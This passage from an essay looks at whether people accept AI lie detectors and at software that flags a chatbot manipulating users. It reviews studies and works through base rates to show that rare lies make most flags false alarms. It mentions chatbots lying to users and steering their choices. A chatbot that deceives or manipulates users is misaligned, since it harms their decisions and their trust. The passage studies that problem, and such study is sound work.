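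People may more readily accept an accusation against a chatbot than against a person, because a chatbot has nothing to lose. But Loconte and colleagues mentioned no penalty for the writers, and their participants still resisted accusations. Overconfidence is more likely to carry over to chatbots, since most people in Li and colleagues' study felt sure they could spot problems with AI.

Ordinary users would probably ask for a program's verdict even less often than those judges did, because the judges knew that half of the statements were lies, while most chatbot users have no such warning. An automatic flag avoids this problem because users don't have to ask for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes software that watches a conversation for manipulation by the chatbot and alerts the user. The study compared no intervention with four versions of the software, which differed in when they stepped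 in and how they engaged the user. One measure was how often people chose the option the chatbot was steering them towards. A fall in that figure could mean that people had recognised the manipulation, or only that they had become less willing to take any advice from the chatbot.

If lies were rare, most automatic flags would be wrong. Von Schenk and colleagues' program caught 81 per cent of lies but also flagged 47 per cent of true statements. If one reply in 100 were a lie, about 98 per cent of its flags would be false alarms. At that rate, even a program that correctly classified 89 per cent of both lies and truths would be wrong in about 92 per cent of its accusations. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment, where half of the statements were lies, people lost accuracy by resisting the accurate AI's accusations. With an assistant that rarely lies, people would usually be right to resist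 them, unless the flag came with evidence they could check.
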